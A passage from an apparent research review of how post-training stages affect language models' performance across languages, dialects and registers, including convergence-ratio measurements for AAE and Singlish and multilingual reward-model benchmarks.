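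Scores can also depend heavily on the form of the answer. Ryan and colleagues also tested the Chinese model Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, which at first did worse than its base model because it explained its guesses and ran out of tokens before naming the word. With its chat format and a limit of 100 tokens, it did better than the base model and scored highest in US English. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a standard test by about 35 points, and 95% of the gain came from the model more often putting its final answer in a box, as the test's format required. Its accuracy on boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%.

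Prompt wording can matter as much as training. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten model lines through every training stage to see whether replies match the user's variety. One base model's score for matching informal style rose from 0.023 to 0.413 when they changed only how they presented the request. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) similarly concludes that apparent transfer of skill between languages may often be a better grasp of the test's format.

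There are two further reasons to suspect a hidden gap. First, Mistral SFT and OpenChat learned from different datasets, but the gain in Indian English was 52% of the US gain in one and 56% in the other. The similarity suggests a common cause in the base model or in the games, though both datasets could also favour American usage. Second, Yang found that base models predict AAE text less well than SAE text, though MD3 doesn't test AAE separately.

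But SFT doesn't always favour US English. Ryan and colleagues also tested Yi-6B-Chat, another Chinese model, which had SFT but no preference fine-tuning. It gained 7.4 points in Indian English, 4.0 in US English and 2.4 in Nigerian English, so its gap between US and Indian English narrowed.

### Newer models, with a fairer test of the base model

One way to avoid scores near zero is to give the base model some solved examples. In *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave each model two examples before asking it to copy an answer from a passage. Their test, XQuAD, has the same 1,190 questions in 12 languages. Its F1 score measures, from 0 to 100, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. The base models scored between 62 and 86 in English, so they could do the task.

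The table gives the English score minus the average for the other languages, before and after all post-training.

| Model | Passage and question not in English: before | After | Only the question not in English: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7 | 12.9 | 27.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.7 | 9.2 | 23.7 | 10.2 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 14.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −3.7 | 10.2 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
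| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.9 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.5 | 8.2 | 13.6 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V2 Lite 16B | 16.2 | 20.4 | 29.2 | 16.3 |

When both passage and question were in a language other than English, the gap widened in six of the seven models. The exception was Mistral, whose English score fell by 17.6 points, but the other languages lost a larger share of their scores. The base models scored far above zero, so it is harder to attribute these results to an existing gap that low scores had hidden.

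When the passage was in English and only the question was in another language, the gap narrowed in five of the seven. This was partly because base models often replied in the question's language when they were supposed to answer in English. That mistake accounted for 60% of wrong answers from the Llama 3.1 70B base model, but only 0.2% after post-training. Post-training can therefore help someone who asks in Arabic about an English document, but help less, or do harm, when the document is also in Arabic.

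These comparisons combine every stage of post-training, but Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on the instruction data from Tülu 3. The gap with a non-English passage and question was 12.0 points, close to the 12.9 for Meta's chat version, so ordinary fine-tuning on example replies was enough to produce almost all of the widening.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared base and post-trained versions of six model families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, in 101 languages. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as a verb that does or doesn't agree with its subject, and checked whether it found the grammatical one more probable. Guessing would give 50%. These are averages over the largest model in each family, with languages grouped by the amount of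 text in a large web crawl:

| Text in the web crawl (tokens) | Base model | Post-trained | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 97.9 | 94.5 | 3.3 | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 93.9 | 89.9 | 3.9 | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 83.2 | 79.0 | 4.2 | 13% |
| 10 million or less | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.8 | 18% |

The languages with the least text lost the fewest points, and the gap in points between the top and bottom groups narrowed slightly. But those languages started only 15 points above chance, and they lost almost a fifth of that margin. Counting points understates the harm to them because they started so low. In the word game, a low starting point may instead have hidden a gap between languages.

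Some of the loss may come from the test itself. Chen and Jumelet gave base models plain sentences and post-trained models the same sentences inside a chat format, where a lone sentence with no request is unusual. The loss also varied by developer. In the languages with the most text, Gemma 4 lost 7 points and Qwen 3.5 lost 1, so post-training does not always cause a large loss.

Safety training may also affect languages unevenly. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares safety-trained models with counterparts that lack this training and finds that usefulness consistently drops more for non-English users. The study did not retrain models with and without safety training, which would have been a more controlled test.

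### The preference stage on its own

Few newer releases allow a direct comparison of SFT and preference fine-tuning, but Gamayun, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, does. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports that DPO raised the model's score on IFEval, an English test of following instructions, from 40.7 to 56.2. On MMLU, the knowledge test, the English score rose by 0.2 points and the Russian score stayed at 41.2. None of the six Russian scores changed by more than a point.

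DPO raised the model's English score by 15 points on IFEval, which measures instruction following. The developers report no Russian version of IFEval, so the results don't show whether Russian improved by a similar amount. On knowledge questions, DPO made almost no difference in either language.

Raj and colleagues studied a model that covers English and eight Indian languages. It lost ability in the Indian languages at two stages. The first was reinforcement learning on mathematics, tool use, structured output and multiple-choice questions, which used no preference judgments. On XQuAD, the model's English score rose by 11.7 points and its score in the Indian languages fell by 19.3, even though its scores on most other Indian-language tests improved. The share of Indian-language questions that the model answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. None of the rewards penalized switching language.

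In a second round, the developers started from a different version of the model, which had extra training in Indian languages, and trained it against a reward model they had built from preference pairs, some of them in those languages. Its XQuAD score in Indian languages fell from 50.4 to 17.7 in twenty training steps. Raj and colleagues suggest that the reward model may score full explanations higher than the short quotations the test asks for, but they did not test this. In the same round, the model got about five points better at following instructions about a supplied passage in an Indian language. The XQuAD loss during preference fine-tuning is large, but it comes from one run, and without an English score for that round there is no way to tell whether the gap widened.

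Whether a stage helps can also depend on how success is measured. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, gave the released chat model Qwen3-4B further SFT on mathematics solutions in six languages. In the five languages other than English, the share of correct final answers fell from 76% to 61%. But the share of responses that were correct, complete and reasoned in the user's language rose from 29% to 60%, because the original model had mostly reasoned in English.

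Comparisons between finished model lines can't show which difference in training matters. Zephyr and Starling share a base model but differ in SFT data, preference data and training method, so any of these could explain why one model's TyDiQA scores fell in most languages and the other's rose. Comparing versions within one line isolates a stage, but the order of the stages still affects the result. Zephyr had already learned to play the word game during SFT, which left less for preference fine-tuning to improve or distort. If developers had applied DPO directly to the Mistral base model, the preference stage might have produced much of the widening that Ryan and colleagues found in SFT.

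## Dialect and register: what replies and training updates favour

The tests so far mostly measure whether a model understands its user. A model can understand AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, and still answer everyone in standard English. In ten model lines whose developers released every post-training stage, replies became more standard during both SFT and preference fine-tuning. Preference fine-tuning also favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching AAE or Singlish, but SFT did too, and the base models already matched British spelling best. Standard replies are also not clearly worse, since AAE speakers in several studies preferred SAE from a text chatbot.

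### Measuring whether a reply matches the user

Kou and colleagues wrote 287 requests for advice, explanations, opinions, small talk and the like. They produced each request in SAE, in an informal and a formal version of standard English, and in British, Australian, Appalachian and Singapore English, AAE and Nigerian Pidgin. In one request, a user wants advice because a work budget no longer covers theatre tickets for a sister. The AAE version has "who keep dragging me", "the budget been canceled" and "y'all" where the SAE version has "keeps", "has been" and "you". The content is the same, so a consistent difference between the replies must come from the wording. However, software made these changes by rule, and nobody rated how natural the results sound.

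The ten model lines are OLMo-2 at four sizes, two OLMo-3 models, Tülu 2 at two sizes, Tülu 3 and Zephyr. The researchers tested the base model for seven of these lines.

To score a text, they count how often it uses a variety's features and how often it uses the standard form where a feature was possible:

$$D_v(x) = \frac{\text{features of variety } v \text{ used in } x}{\text{features used} + \text{opportunities not taken}}$$

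The convergence ratio then compares replies with requests:

$$\mathrm{CR}_v = \frac{D_v(\text{replies to } v) - D_v(\text{replies to SAE})}{D_v(\text{requests in } v) - D_v(\text{requests in SAE})}$$

Each $D_v$ is an average over all requests. Suppose the requests in some variety use its features at 50% of opportunities and the SAE versions use them at none. If replies to the first group use them at 6% of opportunities and replies to the second at 1%, the ratio is (6 − 1) ÷ (50 − 0), or 0.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that the replies differ as much as the requests do, and a ratio of 0 would mean that the user's variety makes no difference. Words the model copies from the request don't count. For spelling, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin, many replies offer too few opportunities, so the researchers count features per 100 words instead.

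The AAE score covers only "ain't", "y'all", "finna" or "gon", "done" as in "she done left", and multiple negation. The researchers had to drop other features, such as the missing *-s* in "who keep dragging me", because their software detected them too often in standard text. An assistant explaining how to talk to a boss has little reason to write "finna", so a low AAE score doesn't rule out subtler matching.

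### Replies became more standard

These are the convergence ratios for one line, OLMo-2-7B, with the same chat format at every stage:

| Stage | British spelling | Informal style | AAE | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.174 | 0.413 | 0.017 | 0.055 |
| SFT | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| DPO | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| RLVR | 0.060 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

DPO made models match informal style less in all ten lines and British spelling less in nine. This is good evidence about the preference stage, because the chat format was the same before and after it. The fall during SFT is less certain, because base models have no chat format of their own and their scores depend heavily on how researchers present the request. Kou and colleagues tested six of the lines with three presentations. The falls in matching British spelling and informal style each held under all three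 presentations in only three of those lines.

Formal style was an exception. OLMo-2-7B still had a convergence ratio of 0.141 for formal requests after DPO, so it continued to give more formal replies to users who wrote formally.

SFT had already brought matching for AAE users close to zero, so it could hardly fall further at the preference stage. Replies to 225 real AAE tweets gave much the same result, with ratios of at most 0.017 at any stage after the base model. By this measure, DPO narrowed the gap between British and AAE users in OLMo-2-7B from about 0.12 to 0.06, mainly because matching fell for British users.

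The models could still use AAE features when asked. When told to reply in African American English, OLMo-2-7B after DPO used them at 57% of the rate in authentic AAE, compared with 1% by default. Tülu 3 reached 59% and OLMo-3-7B 41%. A vaguer instruction to match the user's style and register raised the AAE ratio only from 0.001 to 0.003, so AAE speakers who want AAE replies have to name the dialect. The same instruction raised the ratio for British users from 0.058 to 0.104.

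Five commercial chatbots, which the researchers tested on 100 of the requests in October 2026, behaved differently in one respect:

| Chatbot | British spelling | Informal style | AAE | Singlish | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.187 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.207 | 0.022 | −0.003 | 0.020 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.089 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.189 |
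| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.190 | 0.037 | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.385 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.191 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.502 |

All five often replied in Nigerian Pidgin when addressed in it, while no open chat model scored above 0.07 for it. Post-training can therefore leave some low-prestige varieties in a model's replies. This may be because many linguists class Nigerian Pidgin as a separate creole language, and chatbots normally reply in the user's language. AAE isn't classed as a separate language in most training data. This explanation is hard to check because the developers don't release their intermediate stages.

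### What the training updates favoured

Two models that answer everyone in SAE could still have learned different things about dialect users. Kou and colleagues therefore also looked at how each training stage changes the probability of two fixed replies. They took the SFT model's reply to the SAE request and made a second copy in the user's variety, so one reply has "who keeps dragging you" and the other "who keep dragging you". For any request $x$ and reply $y$, the change per token is

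$$\hat r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the reply. For a DPO stage, this is the implicit reward without the factor $\beta$, averaged over tokens. The matching bonus is

$$\mathrm{MB}_v = \big[\hat r(x_v,y_v) - \hat r(x_v,y_{\text{std}})\big] - \big[\hat r(x_{\text{SAE}},y_v) - \hat r(x_{\text{SAE}},y_{\text{std}})\big]$$

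with $y_v$ for the reply in the user's variety and $y_{\text{std}}$ for the standard one. Here is a made-up example for AAE:

| Request | Change for the AAE reply | Change for the SAE reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In AAE | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| In SAE | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

The bonus is −0.03 − (−0.02), or −0.01. Training moved the model away from AAE wording for both users, but further for the one who wrote in AAE. If the model had moved equally far for both, the bonus would be zero, so the matching bonus doesn't detect a bias against AAE wording that is the same whoever asks.

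The table shows the DPO-stage bonuses multiplied by 100. The contrast is the average bonus for British and Australian spelling minus the average for AAE and Singlish.

| Model line | British | AAE | Singlish | Contrast | Adjusted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.2 | −1.8 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.2 | −2.1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
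| OLMo-2-32B | 1.7 | 2.0 | 7.1 | −3.1 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | −1.4 | −2.6 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 1.9 | −1.3 | −0.4 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 0.0 | −1.1 | −1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.9 | −1.8 | −2.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Zephyr | 0.0 | −1.4 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The adjusted contrast controls for the reply's length and its probability under the SFT model. It is positive in all ten lines, with a pooled value of 0.020 per token (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.027). Over a 100-token reply, that difference multiplies the relative odds of the two wordings by about seven. A user might still see no difference. If the AAE wording is a million times less likely than the standard wording under the SFT model, a factor of seven in either direction leaves it extremely rare.

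The adjustment matters most for OLMo-2-32B. Its DPO stage generally raised the probability of unlikely replies, and replies in Singlish or AAE start out less likely than replies in British spelling. Without the adjustment, this stage favoured matching Singlish most. The unadjusted contrast shows what training did to these particular replies, and it favours British and Australian spelling in nine of the ten lines. The adjusted contrast estimates what training would have done if the replies had started out equally likely. The unadjusted contrast deserves at least as much weight as the adjusted one for judging how a released model treats Singlish speakers.

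DPO has no separate reward model, so the low scores that some reward models give AAE text can't be the direct cause of this pattern. The models also had few obvious examples to learn it from, since under 1% of the prompts in two released preference datasets have detectable dialect features. The models may have learned a broad preference for edited, standard prose and applied it more strongly to grammar than to spelling.

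The comparison mixes a variety's social prestige with the kind of feature that marks it. "Colour" is a single word in standard British spelling, whereas "who keep dragging you" is a grammatical construction that isn't standard anywhere. The researchers partly address this by comparing British spelling with Singlish particles such as "lah", which are also single words. The two had bonuses of opposite sign in seven of the ten lines. This makes it less likely that the contrast is purely between words and grammar, but it doesn't show that prestige is the cause.

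### Evidence that the preference stage is not the origin

Post-training lowered the convergence ratios without much changing the order of the varieties, which was already there before preference training. Kou and colleagues ranked the varieties by prestige in advance, using studies of people's attitudes. In OLMo-2-7B, the correlation between this ranking and the convergence ratios was 0.78 in the base model and 0.85 after DPO.

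SFT favoured the same spellings. The adjusted contrast was positive in all four lines where the researchers compared the SFT model with its base. In OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, the unadjusted contrast was larger for SFT (0.035 and 0.032) than for DPO (0.004 and 0.014). RLVR added very little.

The ten-out-of-ten result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the adjusted test, which the researchers added after pre-registering their study (recording their predictions and methods before seeing the main results). The test they had planned gave a positive effect of prestige in nine lines, but the confidence interval excluded zero in only two, and the pooled estimate of 0.006 was easily consistent with zero. The adjusted test may still be the better one, because the planned test had only four varieties from which to estimate the effect of prestige. But the result needs to be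 replicated with the adjusted test specified in advance.

Several predictions failed, most relevantly that the difference in matching between prestigious and stigmatized forms would grow more during preference fine-tuning than during SFT. In OLMo-2-7B, the difference shrank at both stages, from 0.230 in the base model to 0.141 after SFT and 0.087 after DPO. In all ten model lines, it was smaller after DPO than at the first released stage. Chat models also matched neither informal standard English nor stigmatized dialects, though the researchers had expected them to match informal standard English more.

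In line with the main pattern, the adjusted contrast was positive in 12 of 14 further updates and inconclusive in the other two. The updated models include popular ones such as Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B. However, 13 of these comparisons cover all post-training at once, and the only one that isolates a preference stage, in SmolLM3, was inconclusive.

### Retraining with dialect pairs

To test cause and effect, Kou and colleagues also ran DPO themselves, starting from the SFT version of OLMo-2-1B and 120,000 of its original preference pairs. They added pairs in which the preferred reply was in the user's dialect (AAE or Singlish) and the rejected reply was the same text in SAE. Control runs used the same prompts but only standard replies.

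Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs did not detectably change how far replies matched dialect features absent from those pairs. The smallest amount made up 0.8% of the data, close to the natural share of dialect prompts. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, the convergence ratio rose above the control in all four runs, by 0.090, 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027. The researchers had pre-registered only the smaller amounts and added this one later.

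However, the model did not learn to match users well. It inserted between 0.10 and 1.06 dialect features per 100 words into replies to SAE users, who had not used any. Its replies to Singlish users contained up to nine times as many of the trained features as the users' own messages, while its AAE replies contained less than half as many. Simply rewarding dialect replies could therefore impose dialect on people who don't use it and give those who do a caricature of it.

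The researchers then designed what they call calibrated accommodation pairs. In half of these, the preferred reply uses about as much dialect as the user's message, and the rejected reply is standard. In a quarter, the matched reply is preferred over an exaggerated one with dialect in every sentence. In the remaining quarter, the user writes in SAE, and the standard reply is preferred over the exaggerated one. The table shows the results on OLMo-2-1B, with each kind of pair making up a third of the data.

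| Added pairs | Gain in convergence ratio | Extra dialect features per 100 words for SAE users | Dialect in Singlish replies ÷ dialect in requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, original | 0.043 | 0.56 | 2.59 |
| One-sided, rebuilt | 0.201 | 0.38 | 10.41 |
| Calibrated | 0.173 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

The rebuilt one-sided pairs are the fairer comparison because they come from the same software as the calibrated pairs. Compared with them, the calibrated pairs didn't produce more matching overall, but SAE users kept getting SAE replies, and Singlish replies no longer used far more Singlish than the user did. The calibrated pairs also didn't reduce performance on a test of instruction following.

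The method met only two of its five pre-registered criteria. Replies to AAE users had 17% of the users' dialect density, and the model tracked changes in a user's density poorly. It also kept using some dialect when users explicitly asked for Standard English, a serious fault in a feature meant to respect users' choices. On the larger Qwen3-8B, the gain was 0.017, below the required minimum of 0.02.

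When the researchers used the same matched replies as SFT examples and then ran ordinary DPO, convergence didn't rise at all. Either this small model learned something from comparing better and worse replies that it did not learn from imitation, or the later DPO stage erased what it had learned from imitation. Preference data can therefore change how a model responds to dialect, for better or worse, but in these runs that took far more dialect pairs than developers normally have.

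### Understanding a dialect and writing it

In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of teaching models Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They first continued pretraining three open-weight models on about 20 million tokens from a collection of 18 varieties of English. They then applied SFT, followed by DPO, GRPO or the related reinforcement learning method GSPO.

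Scores on tests of understanding depended mainly on continued pretraining and SFT. On VALUE, a set of language tasks rewritten in AAE, Qwen3-8B scored 56.1% as a base model, 50.3% after continued pretraining and 65.6% after SFT. After each of the three later methods, it scored between 64.8% and 66.2%. Some other scores changed more, such as Llama 3.1 8B's 9-point drop under DPO at telling British from American English, but no method consistently improved on SFT.

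What the models wrote did change visibly. For each variety, two native or near-native speakers compared pairs of replies from versions of Llama 3.1 8B without knowing which was which, and chose the more dialectal one. These are the shares of their choices that went to the first version named, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on dialect text, over the ordinary chat model | 48% | 84% | 87% |
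| GRPO aimed at one variety, over GRPO rewarding dialect features in general | 34% | 71% | 85% |
| GRPO aimed at one variety, over SFT on dialect text | 46% | 55% | 38% |

SFT produced recognizable Indian and Northern British English, and reinforcement learning didn't improve on it. GRPO, whose reward came mostly from a program that detects dialect features, raised that program's scores more than the other methods did. But in a three-way choice, speakers picked DPO most often for Indian and Northern British English, and GSPO for Australian English. One GRPO model wrote that some advice would "align with me core values". "Me" for "my" is a real Northern British feature, but it sounds odd in management jargon.

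With two speakers per variety and 50 judgments per comparison, differences of a few points mean little, and the speakers' agreement on Australian English was close to chance. The three varieties also differ from AAE in social standing, and software rather than speakers wrote most of the dialect training text. Still, the experiment supports asking separately how preference fine-tuning affects a model's understanding and how it affects its writing. The word game in MD3 and the problems in ReDial both test understanding, so the small effect of preference fine-tuning on the word game doesn't mean that it leaves the model's writing unchanged.

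### Register: how chat models' style departs from people's

Chat models vary their register less than people do. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave models about 500 words from each of thousands of English texts, including podcasts, fiction, news and academic articles, and asked for 500 more words in the same style. They then compared the models' text with the original continuation on 66 features of grammar and style.

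The Llama 3 base models used most features at rates close to people's. After Meta's post-training, the instruction-tuned versions moved towards a dense style full of nouns. These versions and OpenAI's GPT-4o models used present participle clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate. They also used more nouns made from verbs and adjectives than people did, such as "destruction" and "consumption". GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. Making the models larger didn't bring them closer to human style.

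This test favours base models, because pretraining teaches them to continue a text in the same style. A chat model that writes a tidier paragraph than the podcast it was asked to continue may be doing what most of its users want. Reinhart and colleagues also couldn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference fine-tuning, because Meta released only the base and final versions. Kou and colleagues partly address this problem with ten lines that have separate training stages, and matching of informal style fell during DPO in every one.

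Other studies also find that chat models have a narrow stylistic range. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports that a Llama 3.1 base model came closest overall to human texts across several dimensions of style. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), none of seven instruction-tuned models reproduced the human mix of features in five registers, even when given up to three human examples. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) finds that 2025 models used less varied words and sentence structures in news writing than an earlier generation did, although human news writing had stayed the same.

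*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) appears to be an exception. The tuned models shared more sentence structures with the text they were answering than base models did. But they also shared more with unrelated texts, probably because their replies contain more of the structures being counted. Once the researchers allowed for this, the base models were more likely to reuse structures from the text they were answering. The convergence ratio avoids this problem by subtracting the replies to SAE requests.

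A narrow range of registers affects standard English speakers too, but it would widen a gap between groups if dialect users got especially formal replies. Kou and colleagues tested for this by comparing replies to dialect users with replies to people who wrote equally informal standard English. After DPO, the replies to dialect users were slightly less formal in 19 of 24 combinations of model and variety, and more formal in none.

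### Is a standard reply a worse reply?

Nothing so far shows that users want replies in their own dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans about seven situations, including customer service, school software, personal assistants and autocomplete for emails and text messages. For each, they could choose SAE, AAE, automatic adaptation to the user, switching between the two, or no preference. Most favoured either SAE or switching. SAE was the more popular choice for emails, and automatic adaptation was more acceptable for text messages.

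Another 228 Black Americans judged passages in AAE without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They found the models' AAE about as authentic as transcripts of real interviews, and neither mocking nor offensive. Speakers in the earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged imitation less favourably, finding it more stereotyping, but the tasks were different. In this study, the models had authentic examples to work from and continued somebody else's words, whereas in the earlier one a chatbot replied to users in their own dialect.

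Authentic AAE may also be unwelcome from a chatbot. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite a chatbot's side of 100 conversations in light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve students who regularly speak AAE rated the results. The SAE version scored best on every quality, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role. Heavy AAE scored worst, probably because the models relied on respelling words to imitate pronunciation. Some raters also noted that most of the models sounded like young men.

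The result changed when the chatbot spoke. Eight students listened to the conversations and rated an African American voice above a standard voice on every quality when both used standard wording. Light AAE in that voice also improved ratings of warmth and similarity to the listener. So the students disliked dialect in a chatbot's writing but didn't object to a chatbot that sounded like them. The groups were small, came from one university, and judged other people's conversations rather than their own.

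A much larger experiment also found a preference for SAE. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, showed 498 AAE speakers two short videos and asked difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a watch. An SAE assistant suggested answers for one video and an AAE assistant for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves. They accepted more of the SAE assistant's suggestions, trusted it more and preferred it overall. A group of 487 speakers of Queer slang also relied more on the SAE assistant, but they had no significant overall preference, and the assistant that used their slang felt more like a social presence to them. The preferences of one variety's speakers are thus a poor guide to those of another's.

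Habit may explain part of this. Finch and colleagues suggest that people expect SAE from technology because they have rarely encountered anything else, and that their preferences could change with experience. The video experiment also used factual questions, where a standard style may sound more authoritative. The survey found more interest in AAE for casual conversation.

A convergence ratio near zero is therefore weak evidence of poor quality in written replies to AAE speakers. A model that always answered AAE in AAE would probably please fewer of them. A better measure would be whether users get the variety they ask for. By that standard, the open models do fairly well on AAE features and less well on Singlish. When asked for Singlish, OLMo-2-7B used its features at only 29% of the authentic rate. None of the three studies included speakers of Singlish or Nigerian Pidgin, so it is unknown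 whether Nigerians welcome the Pidgin replies that commercial chatbots already give them.

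## Tests of reward models in many languages

Researchers can measure a reward model's pairwise accuracy without training a chat model on it. In a large 2024 test, accuracy outside English fell on average by about 3% for judge models and by more than 8% for other reward models. The best models since then lose only 1 or 2 points on the same test. However, the test leaves out the languages with the least text, and accuracy on it has been a poor predictor of the quality of chat models trained with these reward models.

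### How M-RewardBench works

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) is a translation of RewardBench, a set of 2,985 English prompts, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the prompts and replies into 23 languages (22 if simplified and traditional Chinese count as one), and people then checked the translations. The researchers removed prompts with several errors, prompts that work only in English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon", and some coding tasks that translate badly.

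This left 2,869 pairs in each language. The Chat category has 296 pairs about ordinary requests, and Chat-Hard has 407 in which the worse reply is harder to spot. Safety has 736 pairs, mostly about when to refuse, and Reasoning has 1,430 on mathematics and code.

The researchers tested three types of reward model: the separate reward models used in standard RLHF, which they call classifiers; chat models trained with DPO, scored by their implicit reward; and judge models.

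### How much accuracy falls outside English

All the models were less accurate on average in the other languages than in English. The judge models lost 3% on average and 6% at worst. Classifiers and DPO models each lost more than 8% on average, and the worst model of each type lost more than 13%.

The next table shows where the ten top-scoring models on M-RewardBench lost accuracy, in percentage points. Seven are judge models, two are classifiers and one is a DPO model.

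| Category | Judge models | Classifiers and DPO model | All ten, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.7 | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Chat-Hard | 6.1 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Safety | 4.4 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| Reasoning | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

(The published averages differ by up to 0.2 points from the averages of the ten models' individual results.)

The largest losses were in Chat, where URM Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier, lost 20.8 points and Tülu 2 13B DPO lost 20.4. This is worrying because preference judgments are mainly used for ordinary requests. Model size explains some of the difference between the types of model, since the judge models include GPT-4 Turbo and two models with 70 billion parameters. But Gemma 2 9B, a judge model about as small as the classifiers, lost only 0.6 points in Chat.

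Averages over 23 languages also hide large differences between them. These are overall accuracies for five of the models:

| Model | Type | Portuguese | Hindi | Persian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | judge model | 83.9 | 83.2 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | judge model | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.5 | 75.0 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | classifier | 79.4 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 64.0 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO model | 73.4 | 59.4 | 57.5 | 59.8 |
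| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | classifier | 75.2 | 56.3 | 57.7 | 57.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo is almost equally accurate in all four languages, while Tülu 2.5 is considerably better than guessing in Portuguese but only slightly better in Hindi. Across the 23 models with published results, accuracy averages about 70% in Portuguese and 64% in Persian.

Gureja and colleagues find that reward models tend to do better in languages with more data. But the amount of data can't be the only factor, because the models average 69% accuracy in Romanian, which they class as mid-resource, and about 65% in Hindi, which they class as high-resource. Accuracy was highest in languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script.

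Another part of the test includes human ratings of translations between English and either German or Chinese, so it comes closer to measuring whether a model can recognize good German. When two translations had similar ratings, GPT-4o picked the better one 61% of the time for translations into German and 71% for translations into English. With 100 pairs in each direction, that difference could be chance, but 61% is low for a model that was among the best judges available.

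### How often the verdict changes with the language

A reward model can have similar accuracy in two languages and still rank the same pairs of responses differently. If it ranks 90% of pairs correctly in English and 85% in Hindi, its rankings could differ on as few as 5% of pairs or as many as 25%, depending on how much its errors overlap.

Gureja and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

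$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

Here $a$ is the share of pairs on which the English verdict and the other verdict agree, and $e$ is the share expected to agree by chance. If a model picks each reply about half the time, $e$ is 0.5 and the share of changed verdicts is $(1-\kappa)/2$. A kappa of 0.8 would then mean one verdict in ten changed, and a kappa of 0.6 would mean one in five did.

No model gave perfectly consistent verdicts across languages (a kappa of 1). The researchers published kappas rather than the share of verdicts that changed, so these results can't be compared directly with the losses in accuracy. Llama 3 70B was more consistent across languages than Gemma 2 9B, though less accurate. Most disagreements were in the Chat category. Judge models changed their verdicts less in Reasoning and Safety, where one reply is more clearly right.

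### Could bad translations explain the losses?

Bad translations probably explain some of the loss. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google's translations with those of a weaker system, NLLB, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Google's translations are imperfect too, so translation errors could explain much of the 3% average loss among judge models. A 20-point loss in Chat would be hard to explain this way, especially since GPT-4o lost less than 3 points on the same text.

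The researchers also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish which reply they preferred. The speakers agreed with the English labels on 80% to 87% of a sample before the filtering, and on 94% to 98% afterwards. Most disagreements were about safety, where speakers preferred a helpful but harmful reply to a refusal. The researchers discussed these cases with the speakers and updated the labels, so the final figures aren't fully independent evidence that the translations are good. Nobody did the same check for Persian, Hebrew or Greek, where several reward models did worst.

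### What a lower accuracy costs

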